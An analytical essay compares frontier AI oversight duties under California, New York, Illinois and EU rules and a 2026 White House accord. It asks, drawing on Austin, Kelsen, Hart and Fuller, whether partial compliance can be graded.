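# Partial compliance with frontier AI oversight: whether it can be graded, and how

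## What AI oversight rules require and how they can be met in part

In the summer of 2025 xAI, the developer of the Grok models, signed the safety and security chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI but declined to sign the chapters on transparency and copyright. The EU's AI Act binds the company on all three subjects whether it signs or not, so there are at least three answers to whether xAI complies. The answers on transparency and copyright depend on what the company can show in place of a signature.

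Frontier AI oversight is government supervision of frontier developers, the firms that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. An oversight regime combines the firms' duties with the bodies that receive information, check conduct and respond to breaches. Nearly all of this oversight is new. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the European Commission could not enforce the AI Act's rules for these models until 2 August 2026. New York's RAISE Act starts on 1 January 2027, and the heaviest duties in Illinois' SB 315 start on 1 January 2028. These laws place many duties on each firm, and partial compliance means meeting only some of them, or meeting one late, incompletely or only some of the time. The question is whether anyone can grade such conduct, or whether an oversight regime can only be present or absent.

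### Whom the rules bind

All three state laws use computing power to define the models they cover. The California statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a public archive of AI legislation, defines a "frontier model" as one that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, including later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model, or begins to, is a frontier developer. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, together with its affiliates. Most of the demanding duties apply only to large developers. New York's law does not cover firms that only build on someone else's model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm summary.

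New York's legislature repealed the first version of RAISE and replaced it with a new article, as the amending bill on the New York State Senate's website shows. Some later summaries seem to give outdated figures. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, still attribute to New York a $100 million test for computing costs, which appears to come from the earlier text.

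The EU AI Act's safety duties apply to models trained with 10^25 or more operations, a tenth of the American threshold, unless the European AI Office (the Commission's unit for these models) grants a waiver. This interpretation comes from *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the evaluation group METR. California and the Code both list mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape control as risks. The Code also includes harmful manipulation, while California includes serious crimes that a model commits without human supervision. Coverage, the share of relevant firms, models and activities that the rules reach, is therefore wider in the EU than in any American state. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS, reaches the same conclusion.

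### What the duties are

None of these laws creates a licence in the strict sense, a permit that an official can refuse because a model looks too dangerous. Registration comes closest. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in Illinois from 1 January 2027 unless they have a current disclosure statement on file and have paid a fee. The Act requires the statement to list names, addresses, owners and contact people. New York requires a similar statement, which firms renew every two years, and also charges large developers for the office that supervises them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

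The American laws centre on the published safety framework, a developer's own document on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. California requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering ten topics, including the capability thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous, the protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks of using a model inside the company before release. The statute leaves most of the content to the firm, but a firm that breaches its own published framework can face a civil penalty, so each firm writes a good part of the rule it will be judged by. Kodama and Chen add that New York requires more detail in these documents than California does.

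Every frontier developer in California must also publish a report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the developer's website, a means of contact, the release date, the model's languages and types of output, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. A smaller developer could supply all of this without discussing danger. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under the framework. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Illinois imposes the same duty but has its agency agree to changes in the schedule, as appropriate.

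Incident reports are due much sooner. Each law defines a reportable incident in its own way, and the deadlines differ even where the definitions agree. California allows 15 days from discovery. Illinois allows 72 hours from when the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, and New York allows the same, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Code of Practice sets deadlines by type of harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. Signatories must then submit an interim report at least every four weeks while the incident lasts and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

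The laws differ most on outside audits. California and New York leave third-party assessment optional. Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and gives the auditor access to unredacted documents. The Code requires its signatories to let independent external evaluators test each new model, unless it is as safe as one already assessed. These evaluators don't check whether the firm did what the rules require, as the Illinois auditor does, so a model could pass its tests even if the firm had broken half its reporting duties.

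Answering a regulator's questions is mainly a European duty so far. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers, and refusing a request for information is itself punishable (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). The voluntary Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters cover providers of general-purpose models in general, and the safety and security chapter covers the most capable models. A firm that does not sign the Code must show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's point by point. In its guidelines, which Kodama and Chen quote, the Commission warns such firms to expect more requests for information.

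Side by side, the duties look like this ("large" marks those that only large frontier developers owe; the other state duties fall on all frontier developers):

| Duty | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | None | Statement renewed every two years (large) | Before operating, from 1 January 2027; yearly (large) | Notice within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold |
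| Safety framework | Since 1 January 2026; yearly review (large) | From 1 January 2027 (large) | From 1 January 2028; yearly review (large) | Under the Code, since August 2025 |
| Report at release | By deployment | By deployment, from 1 January 2027 | By deployment | Before the model reaches the market |
| Incident report | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm |
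| Outside check | Optional | Optional | Yearly audit from 1 January 2028 (large) | External tests of new models, with exceptions |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | State oversight office | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | European AI Office |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General; the agency for registration | European Commission |

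In the Illinois column, the framework duty does not begin until 2028, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also notes. The Act sets no such later date for the report at release, in which a large developer must summarise the assessments it made under its framework. For a year, then, Illinois seems to require a summary of assessments made under a framework that it does not yet require. In practice, most of these firms will already have a framework because California requires one.

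The US government has so far relied on developers' promises. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order under which the government may examine the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees (Newsday, 2026). On 9 September the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies were still asking the White House to publish the framework behind the order. While the terms remain secret, outsiders cannot judge how well a firm complies with them.

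The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September 2026, is a separate arrangement. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026) says it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, September 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, so a company that dropped its auditor would break its commitment without breaking the law.

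### Four questions that people run together

Someone who asks whether AI oversight "works" may want to know whether a regime exists, whether a given firm adheres to it, how stringent it is, or whether it is effective, and these questions can have completely different answers.

Whether an oversight regime exists at all is harder to judge in real cases than it looks. The Commission expected signatories to follow the Code from August 2025 but had no power to enforce the underlying rules for another year. During that year Europe had duties and a body to receive reports but lacked the means to respond to a breach, so it is unclear whether this counted as an oversight regime. California has a similar but smaller gap. Every frontier developer there must report critical incidents, but the statute's civil penalty for failing to report applies only to large ones. The accord has an auditor, and perhaps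 an overseer (Trump said he would name one), but no legal consequence behind either.

Adherence is how closely a firm's conduct matches the rule that applies to it, and stringency is how much the rule demands. Suppose a developer reports a non-urgent incident ten days after discovering it. The report meets California's deadline with five days to spare but misses Illinois's by a week. A table comparing compliance rates in the two states would therefore make California's developers look more law-abiding just because California's rule is less stringent.

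Frameworks make this worse because their stringency varies between firms under the same law. One company might promise to secure its model weights against the best-equipped foreign intelligence services and mostly succeed, while another promises ordinary corporate security and delivers it in full. The second adheres better to its framework, but the first may well have more secure weights. California's law exposes only the first company to a penalty, which gives lawyers a reason to write cautious frameworks. The Code limits the problem by requiring each signatory's security goal to cover at least insiders and non-state outside attackers.

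Effectiveness is how far the regime reduces the harm it was made to reduce. Full adherence to a strict rule doesn't guarantee it. A firm might file every incident report within the hour to an office with too few staff to read them, or faithfully apply capability thresholds that are set at the wrong level. Evidence of effectiveness will also come slowly. California's emergency office is due to begin publishing anonymised yearly summaries of incidents by 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), and Illinois' first summary is due two years later. These summaries can show how many incidents developers reported and the office reviewed, but not how many the law prevented.

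### How a firm can meet a duty in part

A developer can fall short on adherence itself in several ways, some easier for an outsider to see than others. The following cases are invented, and all involve a large developer under California's law.

The firm may do some of the things it owes and leave others undone. It reports its incidents, say, and never sends the quarterly summaries on internal use. Since those summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests, only the Office of Emergency Services would notice the empty folder. (The office would also have to know that the firm had made an assessment to summarise.)

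A firm may perform a recurring duty only some of the time. For example, it might publish a full report with its flagship model in March and nothing with the upgraded version in June. The firm could defend the omission, because the duty applies only to "substantially modified" models and the firm's own framework describes how it decides when a modification is substantial. Someone therefore has to settle how many reports were due before anyone can count the missed ones.

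A firm may act late, for example by filing an incident report on day 20. Lateness is the easiest failure to measure, provided everyone agrees when the reporting period began. California counts from when the firm discovers the incident, so a firm that spends three weeks deciding whether what it saw was an incident could argue that it discovered one only at the end. New York and Illinois leave less room for this argument, because their reporting periods can start once the firm has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred.

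A document can arrive on time but be incomplete. For example, the report a firm publishes at release might give the results of its risk assessment but omit how far outside evaluators took part. A reader can spot that gap by checking the report against the statute. Redactions are harder to assess. The law permits them for trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, and the firm must describe and justify each one only as far as those concerns allow, so even a heavily redacted document may be lawful.

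Last, the firm may comply in form only. Its framework has a paragraph on each of the ten topics, but its capability thresholds are so vague that no model could ever cross one. Ignoring the framework would be a clear breach, since the firm must implement what it publishes. Vague thresholds are harder to judge. The statute requires the firm to describe how it defines and assesses thresholds, and it has done that, so it would score ten out of ten on a checklist.

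Illinois will be the first of the three states to require someone to assess such failures together. Its auditors must state whether a developer "has substantially complied", and describe and explain any material deviations. The Act defines neither "substantially" nor "material", so the auditors will have to decide how many late or thin documents rule out that finding. The text limits the audit to the section on frameworks, release reports and related duties, although Levi and colleagues describe it as covering the Act's obligations. Incident reporting is in a different section, so an auditor could find substantial compliance at a firm that had missed every 72-hour reporting deadline that year.

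## Whether a legal system can exist by degrees

Legal philosophers have worked on a larger version of the auditor's problem for nearly two centuries. People break the law in every country, so a legal system can't need perfect obedience to exist. But a constitution that a few exiles write and nobody at home has heard of is not the country's law. A set of rules becomes law somewhere between these cases. Philosophers call the deciding factor efficacy, the degree to which people obey a system's rules and officials apply them. They had states in mind, so whether their tests carry over to AI oversight is a separate question.

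### Austin and the habit of obedience

The English jurist John Austin (1790–1859) thought of law as the commands of a sovereign. In *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined* (1832), he identified the sovereign as the person or body that the bulk of a society habitually obeys and that does not habitually obey anyone else. H. L. A. Hart, who criticised this theory in detail in *The Concept of Law* (1961), explained in the chapter *Sovereign and Subject* that on Austin's view a society with law needs a sovereign and obedient subjects as a man needs a backbone.

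Austin called his own test "fallible" because he thought nobody could say precisely how many people make up the bulk of a society, or how often and for how long they must obey before their obedience is a habit. The test works at the extremes: England in ordinary times clearly passed, and the hunting societies of Australia, as he imagined them, clearly failed, because they followed a common leader only in war.

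The English Civil War lies between the extremes. Austin wrote that at the height of the conflict between Charles I and Parliament, England had broken into two independent societies, which later reunited under Parliament's government. He asked exactly when the reunion was complete, and what sort of society the English formed until then. He thought that even someone who knew all the facts couldn't answer these questions with certainty. He compared the difficulty to deciding whether a landlord has given "reasonable notice". The judge may know the rule and exactly what happened, and still not know whether the rule covers it.

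Other parts of his definition are vague in the same way. A father whose isolated family obeys him is not a sovereign, because the group is too small, but a few hundred people might be enough. Saxony counted as independent because it only rarely took orders from the Holy Alliance, the league of monarchies formed after Napoleon's defeat. Austin thought that if the orders had come somewhat more often, Saxony's status might have become impossible to determine.

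This caused practical problems. When Mexico revolted against Spain, neutral countries had to decide when to recognise it as independent. A country that did so too early wronged Spain, and one that did so too late wronged Mexico, yet no government could identify the right moment. Austin still assumed that Mexico changed from one class to another at some point, rather than being partly independent for a time.

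### Kelsen's "by and large"

Hans Kelsen (1881–1973), an Austrian jurist, distinguished whether a rule binds people, which he called its validity, from whether they follow it. Austin's theory treats the two as one. Kelsen's *General Theory of Law and State* (1945) gives the example of a thief who gets away. The law against theft has failed in his case, but it still binds him, because otherwise he wouldn't have broken it.

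For Kelsen, a norm (a binding rule or order) is valid only if it belongs to a legal system that is effective "on the whole". His later wording, in *The Dynamic Aspect of Law*, an extract from his *Pure Theory of Law*, is "by and large". Effectiveness is a condition of a norm's validity, but the norm is valid because someone with authority created it in the way the constitution prescribes. Kelsen compared this to a man's life, which depends on his having been born and continuing to eat but is not the same thing as birth or food.

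Revolutions illustrate this condition. Suppose republicans try to overthrow a monarchy. Their decrees are law if people come by and large to behave as the new constitution requires; otherwise, issuing them is treason under the old law. Even if the old law of contract continues word for word after a successful revolution, in Kelsen's view it is new law with the same content, because its validity now comes from the new constitution. All the rules of a legal order therefore gain or lose their validity together, which makes the change look all-or-nothing.

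The facts that bring the change about are a matter of degree, though, and Kelsen put limits on them at both ends, without giving a figure for either. If people's conduct falls too far short of the rules, the legal order loses its validity. If conduct could never depart from the rules, they would be pointless, because they would only require people to do whatever they already do.

A single rule can also fall out of use while the legal order as a whole remains effective. Kelsen held that such a rule stays valid for a considerable time, but that if people permanently ignore it and officials never apply it, it lapses through desuetude, a custom that repeals the rule as a later statute would. He thought no legislature could prevent this by statute. The legal theorist Calvo Soler notes that desuetude was the only way of eliminating norms that Kelsen thought every legal system had. In the later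 book, Kelsen made efficacy a condition of validity for each norm as well as for the whole order, and he applied this even to a court judgment that nobody ever carries out.

In *The Efficacy Condition*, the Oxford legal philosopher Thomas Adams treats desuetude more narrowly, as a custom of certain legal systems and not a feature of law in general. Drivers who ignore the speed limit don't abolish it, and a statute that earlier judges overlooked still binds the next one. The disagreement would matter to someone prosecuted under a law unused for eighty years. On Kelsen's view she may have a defence anywhere, but on Adams's she may have one only where the courts recognise the custom. Both treat the old law as either binding or lapsed, not partly valid, even if nobody could name the year it lapsed.

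### Hart's two conditions

Hart replaced Austin's sovereign with a practice among officials. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism*, he set two conditions for a legal system to exist. People must generally obey the rules of behaviour that are valid under the system's own criteria, and officials must accept its secondary rules as common standards for their conduct. Secondary rules set out how to recognise what counts as law, how to change it and how to settle disputes about it.

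The two conditions set different requirements for ordinary subjects and officials. Subjects may obey out of fear or habit, and need not think the rules are any good. Judges and other officials must treat the secondary rules as a standard and criticise one another for departing from it. Green (2008), in *Positivism and the Inseparability of Law and Morals*, stresses how little the general population needs to accept the law under these conditions, though he thinks only really pathological systems confine acceptance to officials.

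Either condition can fail while the other holds. Judges might keep applying a constitution that the public ignores, or the public might keep paying taxes and stopping at red lights while two rival courts each claim to be supreme. A survey of obedience alone would miss the second kind of breakdown, which is the kind to expect early in a coup, when most people are still waiting to see who wins.

### What counts as efficacy

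Hart and Kelsen disagreed about whether punishing violations counts in a legal system's favour. For Kelsen, a rule is effective if people obey it or if courts punish them when they don't. Hart's condition includes only obedience. Adams sides with Kelsen and points to the United States, which he says has the highest imprisonment rate in the world. On Hart's test, the convictions behind that rate count against American law, even though they seem to show that it is working.

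Adams goes further than Kelsen. Because prosecutors often decide not to bring a case and people often don't sue when they could, he counts a law as effective if officials are able to enforce it, whether or not they do. On his view, a legal system exists when people obey most of its laws, or officials enforce them or could do so. This accounts for prosecutors' discretion, but it makes efficacy much harder to observe, because nobody can count the prosecutions a state would have won if it had tried.

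Jeremy Waldron, another legal philosopher, objects to giving enforcement such a large role. If people feel only the bayonets of an occupying army, he argues, they don't live under a legal system, however well the army controls them. Adams replies that enforcement responds to a breach of a rule that already applied to the wrongdoer and follows formal procedures, whereas a soldier can use his bayonet for any purpose. Adams accepts that a legal system could in theory survive almost entirely on enforcement, but he thinks the expense would ruin it in practice.

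The legal philosopher Joseph Raz asked whether obedience and disobedience were the right things to measure. Much of the law gives people powers they have no duty to use, such as the power to make contracts or pass legislation. Raz asked whether how people use these powers matters to a system's existence as much as obedience does. In an example that Adams quotes, a government denies political rights to an ethnic group but appoints some of the group's members to a semi-autonomous legislature, and they protest by refusing to legislate. Raz suggested that this could damage the system as much as civil disobedience does.

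Adams thinks not. A chess player who never moves her bishop is still playing chess, but one who keeps moving it straight ahead is not. He would test contract law by whether people keep their contracts, and a legislature by whether people follow its laws. On his view, the boycott would matter only if it led the wider population to stop obeying. This seems right about contracts, but less so about courts. If the people of some region never use their power to sue and take every quarrel to the village elders, that looks like good evidence that the state's law has little influence there, even if nobody has broken a rule.

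Even the duties are hard to count. Someone who kills nobody today has complied with the law against murder, but we can't sensibly say how many times. It is also unclear how many parking offences should count as much as one assassination. Motive is a further problem, because most people would refrain from murder even if no law forbade it. Frederick Schauer, who wrote on the role of force in law, counts people as obeying only if the law changes what they do. Adams requires only that they would still comply if they had no other reasons to. Anyone who claims that a legal system is 70% efficacious therefore assumes answers to all these questions.

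### Ceasing to exist "to the extent of its deterioration"

Adams goes further, writing that if the law loses control over a substantial part of the population, the system will have ceased to exist "to the extent of its deterioration". He argues that telling someone the law forbids a drug presupposes a working legal system, just as telling someone she is in check presupposes a game of chess. Without a working legal system, people can understand the claim about the drug, but nothing makes it true.

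Institutions alone don't make a legal system, just as a man who appoints himself referee isn't one until the players accept his decisions. The system must actually control people outside its own offices, and where it doesn't, the rights and duties it announces don't exist. It can control one part of a population and not another, so it extends only as far as its control does. It needs to control only a more than trivial number of people to exist at all.

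The legal theorist Brian Tamanaha offered Yap, a group of islands in Micronesia, as a counterexample to the view that a legal system can't exist without general obedience. Under American trusteeship, Yap had a legislature, a few judges and attorneys, and a full code that lawmakers had copied from the United States. Few of the islanders knew what was in the code. They settled many of their problems by traditional means, and most of the islands had no legal presence. Adams answers that American-style law did govern the business of government and much of life in the capital, so the system existed over a smaller area than it claimed. He adds that if it had governed only its own officials, it would have been more like a club with rules for its members.

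His reply to Tamanaha is convincing, but it supports a more modest conclusion than his phrase suggests. In Yap, only the system's reach shrinks; within the capital, it exists as fully as any other. Soviet law likewise lost a territory in his example of Estonia, which fought a "war of laws" with the central Soviet government between 1987 and 1991 and ended as a separate legal entity.

In a country where people everywhere obey about half the laws and officials can enforce few of the rest, a map of where the law holds won't help, because no region differs from any other. For this kind of decline, Adams falls back on Kelsen's "by and large" standard and accepts that it marks only a vague boundary. He says that a system whose control keeps weakening has a deficit in its law up to some point, and after that has no law.

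### Fuller and King Rex

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued that the degree to which a legal system exists depends on how its laws are made. In *The Morality of Law* (1964) he told the story of a king called Rex who tries to reform his country's legal system and fails in eight ways.

Rex repeals the old laws but finds that he can't write general rules, so he decides disputes case by case, and no pattern emerges from his rulings. He then writes a code and keeps it secret. When his subjects complain, he offers to judge each year's disputes once the year is over. They want to know the rules beforehand, so he publishes a code, but nobody can understand it. Experts make it clear, which reveals that it is full of contradictions. The next version is consistent but demands the impossible, such as by making it a crime to sneeze in the king's presence. After his subjects protest, Rex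 amends the code so often that they can't keep up with it. When the text stops changing, he returns to the bench and gives judgments that have nothing to do with it.

Fuller drew eight requirements from these failures. Rules must be general, public, prospective, clear, consistent with one another, possible to obey and reasonably stable, and officials must apply them as announced. He argued that a total failure in any one of these produces something that isn't a legal system at all, rather than a bad one. Short of total failure, a lawmaker can meet each requirement more or less well, and Fuller was willing to say that rules and whole legal systems can "half exist".

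Each requirement is therefore a gate condition, meaning that failing it decides the overall verdict whatever the other scores are. Above that threshold, each requirement can be met to different degrees. A king gains nothing by publishing clear, stable and consistent laws if his judges ignore them entirely. Averaging the eight scores would hide this failure, since seven perfect scores and a zero average 87.5%.

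Total failure must be rare, however, since even a police state usually tells drivers which side of the road to use. Cases are harder to judge when no requirement fails completely but several have badly eroded. Fuller also discussed such cases, using Germany under Hitler as his example, but he gave no formula for adding up the partial failures.

Fuller was also measuring something different from Austin. Rex's subjects may have been willing to obey, but he gave them nothing they could follow. Only the last of Fuller's requirements concerns whether anyone acts on the rules, and it applies to officials. A country whose parliament passed model statutes that nobody obeyed could therefore do well by Fuller's measure and badly by Austin's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adds that a positivist, who thinks the existence of law depends on social facts and not on its merits, can accept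 that law must be minimally clear and public. Green also accepts that Fuller's qualities are real virtues of law, but thinks it is difficult to explain how they bear on whether a legal system exists.

### Three claims about partial existence

People who say that a legal system partly exists can mean three things. They may mean that existence itself has degrees, as Fuller did. They may mean that a system either exists or doesn't, but the boundary is vague and some cases have no clear answer, which was Austin's view of England after the Civil War. Or they may mean that the system fully exists but people only partly obey it, which is how Kelsen described any legal order above his minimum level of effectiveness.

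If Kelsen's revolution happened slowly, the republicans might hold the capital in March, half the country by June and nearly all of it by December. In June, a merchant might ask a judge to enforce a contract that is lawful under the republic's new code but void under the monarchy's.

If legal systems can exist by degrees, we can easily describe June by saying that both legal orders half exist and the republic's is growing, but the judge can't half enforce a contract. If the boundary of existence is vague, there may be no fact in June about whose law governs, and she will have to choose. If the monarchy's law exists fully and people are merely disobeying it, her answer is clear and the merchant loses. But the same reasoning would make him lose in December, when almost nobody obeys the king. To avoid that result, the view that a system exists fully while people obey it in part needs a minimum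 level of obedience below which the system no longer exists, and that boundary is vague too.

Courts have had to consider what makes a revolution successful, and Adams lists the upheavals in Pakistan in 1958, Rhodesia in 1965 and Uganda in 1966 as examples. Critics complained that Kelsen's theory did not settle when a new legal order had begun. Adams replies that often there is no clear answer. Green similarly argues that where the concept of a legal system is indeterminate, people can settle a dispute only by stipulation, which may be useful but can't be true or false. On this view, a court ruling in the middle of a revolution would be wrong to present its decision as a discovery.

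Fuller's claim that a legal system can "half exist" doesn't help the judge, and his reason for it is open to question. He saw law as a purposeful enterprise, and enterprises succeed by degrees. But an enterprise can exist fully and succeed only partly, as when a rescue saves half the crew. Fuller could answer that law is the result of the enterprise rather than the attempt, so it can half exist in the way a half-built bridge does. Even then, it would be more useful to know which parts of the system exist.

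If a state controls its coast but not its highlands, saying that its legal system 60% exists leaves out where it exists, which is the most useful fact. Adams would say that it exists on the coast. Another view is that a legal system can exist fully even when people only partly obey it. On that view, the state's law is valid everywhere, and the highlanders are disobeying it.

The choice between these descriptions can affect what the highlanders owe. Suppose they pay no tax for ten years, then the state retakes the region and bills them for the whole period. If its law was valid there all along, they owed the money and broke the law every year. If the system had ceased to exist in the highlands, they owed nothing, and the government can collect only by taxing them retroactively, which was one of King Rex's mistakes. They might still owe the tax under Adams's own test, because the law was in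 force there if the government could have sent its collectors into the hills at any time and didn't bother.

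## Where the comparison with legal systems fails

Austin, Kelsen and Hart asked what must be true of a whole society for it to have law. An AI oversight regime places a few dozen duties on a few companies, and most such regimes sit inside an existing legal system. The three theorists' tests give odd results for something this small, and the reasons differ from test to test.

### A statute that nobody follows

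If every large developer in California ignored SB 53 for a year, publishing no frameworks and reporting no incidents, the statute would still be law. It is valid because the legislature passed it as the constitution prescribes, and because Californians generally obey the state's laws and its courts apply them. Kelsen's condition concerns the whole legal order, which people sustain by following traffic, tax and contract law, whatever a few AI firms do. He did accept that a single rule can lapse through disuse, but only after a considerable time.

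Other things could end the statute at once. The legislature could repeal it, as New York's did with the first version of RAISE. Congress could override it, since the text in AGORA's archive says the act does not apply where federal law preempts it. Even then, the firms might keep publishing frameworks as before because their customers had come to expect them, and California would still have the conduct the statute had required.

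Asking whether the regime "exists" therefore combines the question of whether its rules are valid, which a lawyer can usually look up, with the question of whether it is in operation. A regime is in operation when firms make the required filings, somebody reads them and somebody responds to breaches, all of which can happen to different degrees. One part of SB 53 is valid but not in operation: the enacted section on CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster, becomes operative only if a budget act funds it. The duty to report incidents could end up in much the same state if the Office of Emergency Services never set up a channel for reports, even though no clause would mark the duty as inoperative.

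Adams's phrase about a system ceasing to exist "to the extent of its deterioration" refers to a legal system losing its hold on a population, so it doesn't fit SB 53. If SB 53 deteriorates, one statute works badly, but California's legal system works as well as before.

### A handful of firms

Hart's "generally obeyed" and Austin's "bulk" of society make sense for millions of people. In the United States, only five to ten firms build frontier systems, according to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025). That is about the size of a family, and Austin ruled out a father and his obedient family as too small a group for his test.

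In a large population, differences between individual lawbreakers more or less average out, but there are too few frontier AI firms for that. If seven of eight firms comply, the compliance rate is 87.5%, which would be respectable across a country's population. The rule has still failed at most of its purpose if the eighth firm has by far the most capable model.

Partial compliance with treaties is also hard to grade. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) asked how to weigh Iraq's consistent respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. Iraq respected three of these five borders, but a compliance score of 60% would be useless. They concluded that nobody can verify how far states comply with their agreements in general.

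The number of firms may grow because, as Ball and Ramakrishnan point out, a fixed computing threshold covers more developers as computing gets cheaper. California could counteract this. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the statute's definitions so that they still identify developers at the frontier. If lawmakers follow the advice, they will deliberately keep the group small.

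Having few firms to oversee is also an advantage. The philosophers had to talk about the population in general because no official can watch everybody. A regulator with eight firms can keep a file on each and see which duties it broke, so it has little need for a verdict on "general" obedience.

### When one breach is enough

Legal systems survive a great deal of crime. In a country with thousands of burglaries a year, the law against burglary still stands and most people feel safe enough. SB 53 is instead aimed at catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

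"By and large" is a poor standard for the duty that matters most here, applying the safeguards that a firm's own risk assessments call for. Most lapses would do no harm, but a single one might do great harm. Compliance of 95% would be a very good result for a tax authority. But if each of eight firms has a 95% chance of keeping this duty throughout a given year, and their failures are independent, the chance that all eight keep it is 0.95 to the power of eight, or about 66%. Over three years it falls to about 29%.

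The point applies only to some duties, such as securing model weights or withholding a model until the safeguards work. A release report that leaves out one of the model's languages endangers nobody, and the law's ordinary tolerance seems right for paperwork of that kind.

Enforcement is a weak substitute for obedience here too. On Adams's account, a law is effective if officials enforce it or could enforce it. Suppose a firm releases a model without the safeguards in its framework, and somebody uses the model in a cyberattack that does a billion dollars of damage. The Attorney General sues and wins the maximum penalty, $1 million for each violation. By Adams's test the law was effective throughout, although a single such penalty is a thousandth of the damage and comes after it. Adams was explaining when law exists, which is a separate matter from whether it achieves its purpose, so his test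 is of limited help to someone who is worried about the attack.

### Rules that the firms can move

Any measure of obedience compares conduct with a rule, and assumes that the person under the rule can't change it. But California's statute allows a large developer to make a material change to its own safety framework if it publishes the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. Suppose a firm's framework requires outside testing before every release, and the testing is running late. The firm could hurry the testers or add the words "where practicable" to the framework. Either way, its measured adherence would be perfect. Kelsen thought a rule was pointless if conduct could never depart from it, and a framework would be such a rule for a firm that always amended it in time.

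People also write rules for themselves in contracts and treaties, but they need the agreement of others to do so. The terms of a contract can't change until the other party agrees. A treaty binds a state only with its consent, but other states negotiate the text too. No outside party has to agree to changes in a safety framework. The public is given the justification for an amendment but has no say in it. A score for adherence is therefore hard to interpret without a record of what the framework required at the start and end of the year.

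### An accord without officials

The White House Accord has no statute behind it, so checking whether a legislature acted cannot settle whether the accord exists. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes two layers of control inside each company, in addition to an external auditor and a board committee. The company monitors its models during training and deployment, and a team checks that the monitoring works. The team and the auditor both report to the board committee, which makes sure the company fixes the problems.

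None of the people doing all this checking is an official in Hart's sense, because Hart's officials share secondary rules and hold one another to them. Under the accord, each company works with its own auditor, with no common auditor appointed by the government and no single method of testing. If one company's auditor accepted a test that another company's auditor thought worthless, nobody would have the authority to decide between them. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which could in time become a way of making rules, but for now the same six companies both make the rules and are subject to them.

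Trump called the accord "almost like a constitution", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. A constitution is meant to settle who makes and applies the rules, but the accord leaves that open. At the signing, he was also considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety but had not specified its members or powers. To meet Hart's condition, any overseer would need more than a title, which Adams's self-appointed referee also had. The companies and anyone else who applied the accord would have to treat the overseer's rulings as settling what the accord requires.

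The accord therefore fails Hart's test for a legal system, but that answer is too crude to be much use, because the six companies might still hire good auditors and act on everything the auditors find. The accord is closer to Adams's club with rules for its members, though it has no committee to settle arguments. People outside the companies still have good reason to want to know how well the accord's rules are kept, just as people who live near a gun club do.

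### What carries over

The tests that fail mostly concern how many people are under the rules, how often they obey, and whether they can change those rules. Hart's condition on officials depends on none of this, so it still applies to AI oversight. A reporting duty achieves little unless somebody receives the reports, whether it falls on one firm or a million. Fuller's idea that total failure on one requirement is enough to fail the whole system also applies. Together, these ideas suggest three gate conditions for an AI oversight regime: a body must receive and read what the firms report, somebody must be able to act on what that body learns, and the firms must know in advance what they must do.

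California meets the condition on paper, but it splits the work between two offices. The Office of Emergency Services must review every incident report that a developer files but can't fine anyone, and only the Attorney General can sue. The statute allows the emergency office to share incident reports with other state agencies but doesn't require it to. If the reports never reached the Attorney General, California would fail the condition in practice, despite having one office that receives reports and another that can act.

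The EU's regime lacked the power to act during the year before the Commission could enforce the underlying rules. The accord, as the companies signed it, fails at the first step because no common body receives the auditors' findings.

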